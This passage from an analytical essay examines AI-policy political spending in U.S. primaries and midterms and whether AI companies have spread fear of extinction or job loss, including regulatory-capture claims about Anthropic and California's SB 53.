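Primaries suit this strategy because turnout is low. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a UA.News article citing TechCrunch, reports that Leading the Future thought its money did more in primaries, both to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI policy. Bores lost his primary 39% to 35% even though his supporters outspent his opponents, so the attacks may not have decided the race. Another lawmaker considering a safety bill might still take them as a warning.

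The election results are weaker evidence than both camps claim. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story, reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, against 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and would have won without it. Donations also don't guarantee that a politician will support the donors' policies. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed with more than $2 million, won the governorship of Florida and came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than they fear the money.

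Opponents of a law also have an easier task than its supporters, because they can stop it in either house or water it down. Bloomberg makes this point about Leading the Future, and it is the strongest reason to take the group's money seriously despite the polls. Researchers could test the money's effect by checking whether lawmakers threatened with a well-funded challenger dropped support for AI bills more often than similar lawmakers who were not.

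Similarly, the donors in Sacks's accusation, who spent a decade placing people in think tanks and government, may have influenced officials without affecting the public at all. Merve Hickok, head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says that money for both camps has polarized the field, and that officials now treat AI safety as something to embrace or reject while civil rights get less attention than they need. Opinion polls can't confirm or refute either claim.

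Campaigns may also change which subjects people think about without changing their opinions. Jacob Coxon's warning drew over 100 million views on X in a day, according to Obsolete. Soon afterwards, more Americans named AI among their top issues, while the share who think it could endanger humanity was about the same as in 2023. Other news was breaking that autumn, so Coxon's post may not have caused the increase.

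### Companies that warn about their own products

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so nobody disputes that AI companies have spread the warning. People disagree about why the companies did so and whether it shaped opinion about AI.

Leaders of the companies with the most to sell have mostly played down the danger of AI, which is evidence against the claim that the industry promotes fear of doom to make its technology look powerful enough to invest in. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that it was overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, said in 2023 that he had never worried about a takeover. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence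 was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when OpenAI was a large business, he was saying that he did not expect extinction.

That pattern refutes the idea of an industry-wide sales pitch, but it doesn't rule out commercial motives at individual companies. A founder can believe a warning and also profit from it, and a small company may gain from a reputation for caution that would be no use to Nvidia.

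The regulatory capture version of the claim has a more plausible actor and a clearer motive, since Anthropic pays for a campaign for stricter rules. But SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, counts against it. The law puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which covers Anthropic and exempts the startups that Sacks says the company is harming. Capture could still happen through later rules, for instance if a licensing system made it hard to release open models. Showing that Anthropic intends this would require internal documents like those in the tobacco case, and none have come to light. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of that company, says that safety advocates are not raising the alarm to help the AI companies, but he worries that many of them are too cozy with those companies.

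The companies have probably done more to spread fear about jobs than about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues mention statements by AI leaders as one reason the subject is so prominent. Ng describes "AI washing", in which businesses that hired too many people during the pandemic blame AI for layoffs. That message reaches far more people than a YouTube sponsorship because it comes through employers and the news, and it concerns the harm people respond to most. It can also spread fear without a plot, since an executive who blames AI for layoffs to impress shareholders frightens workers too.

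None of the studies measures how much these statements have changed opinion. Researchers could test this by giving randomly assigned groups the same forecast of job losses, attributed to an AI company's chief executive, a university economist or nobody, and giving another group no forecast. If the executive's version raised fear the most, people would be treating the warning as inside knowledge. If it raised fear the least, they would be discounting it as a sales pitch, and the companies could not have frightened the public very effectively.
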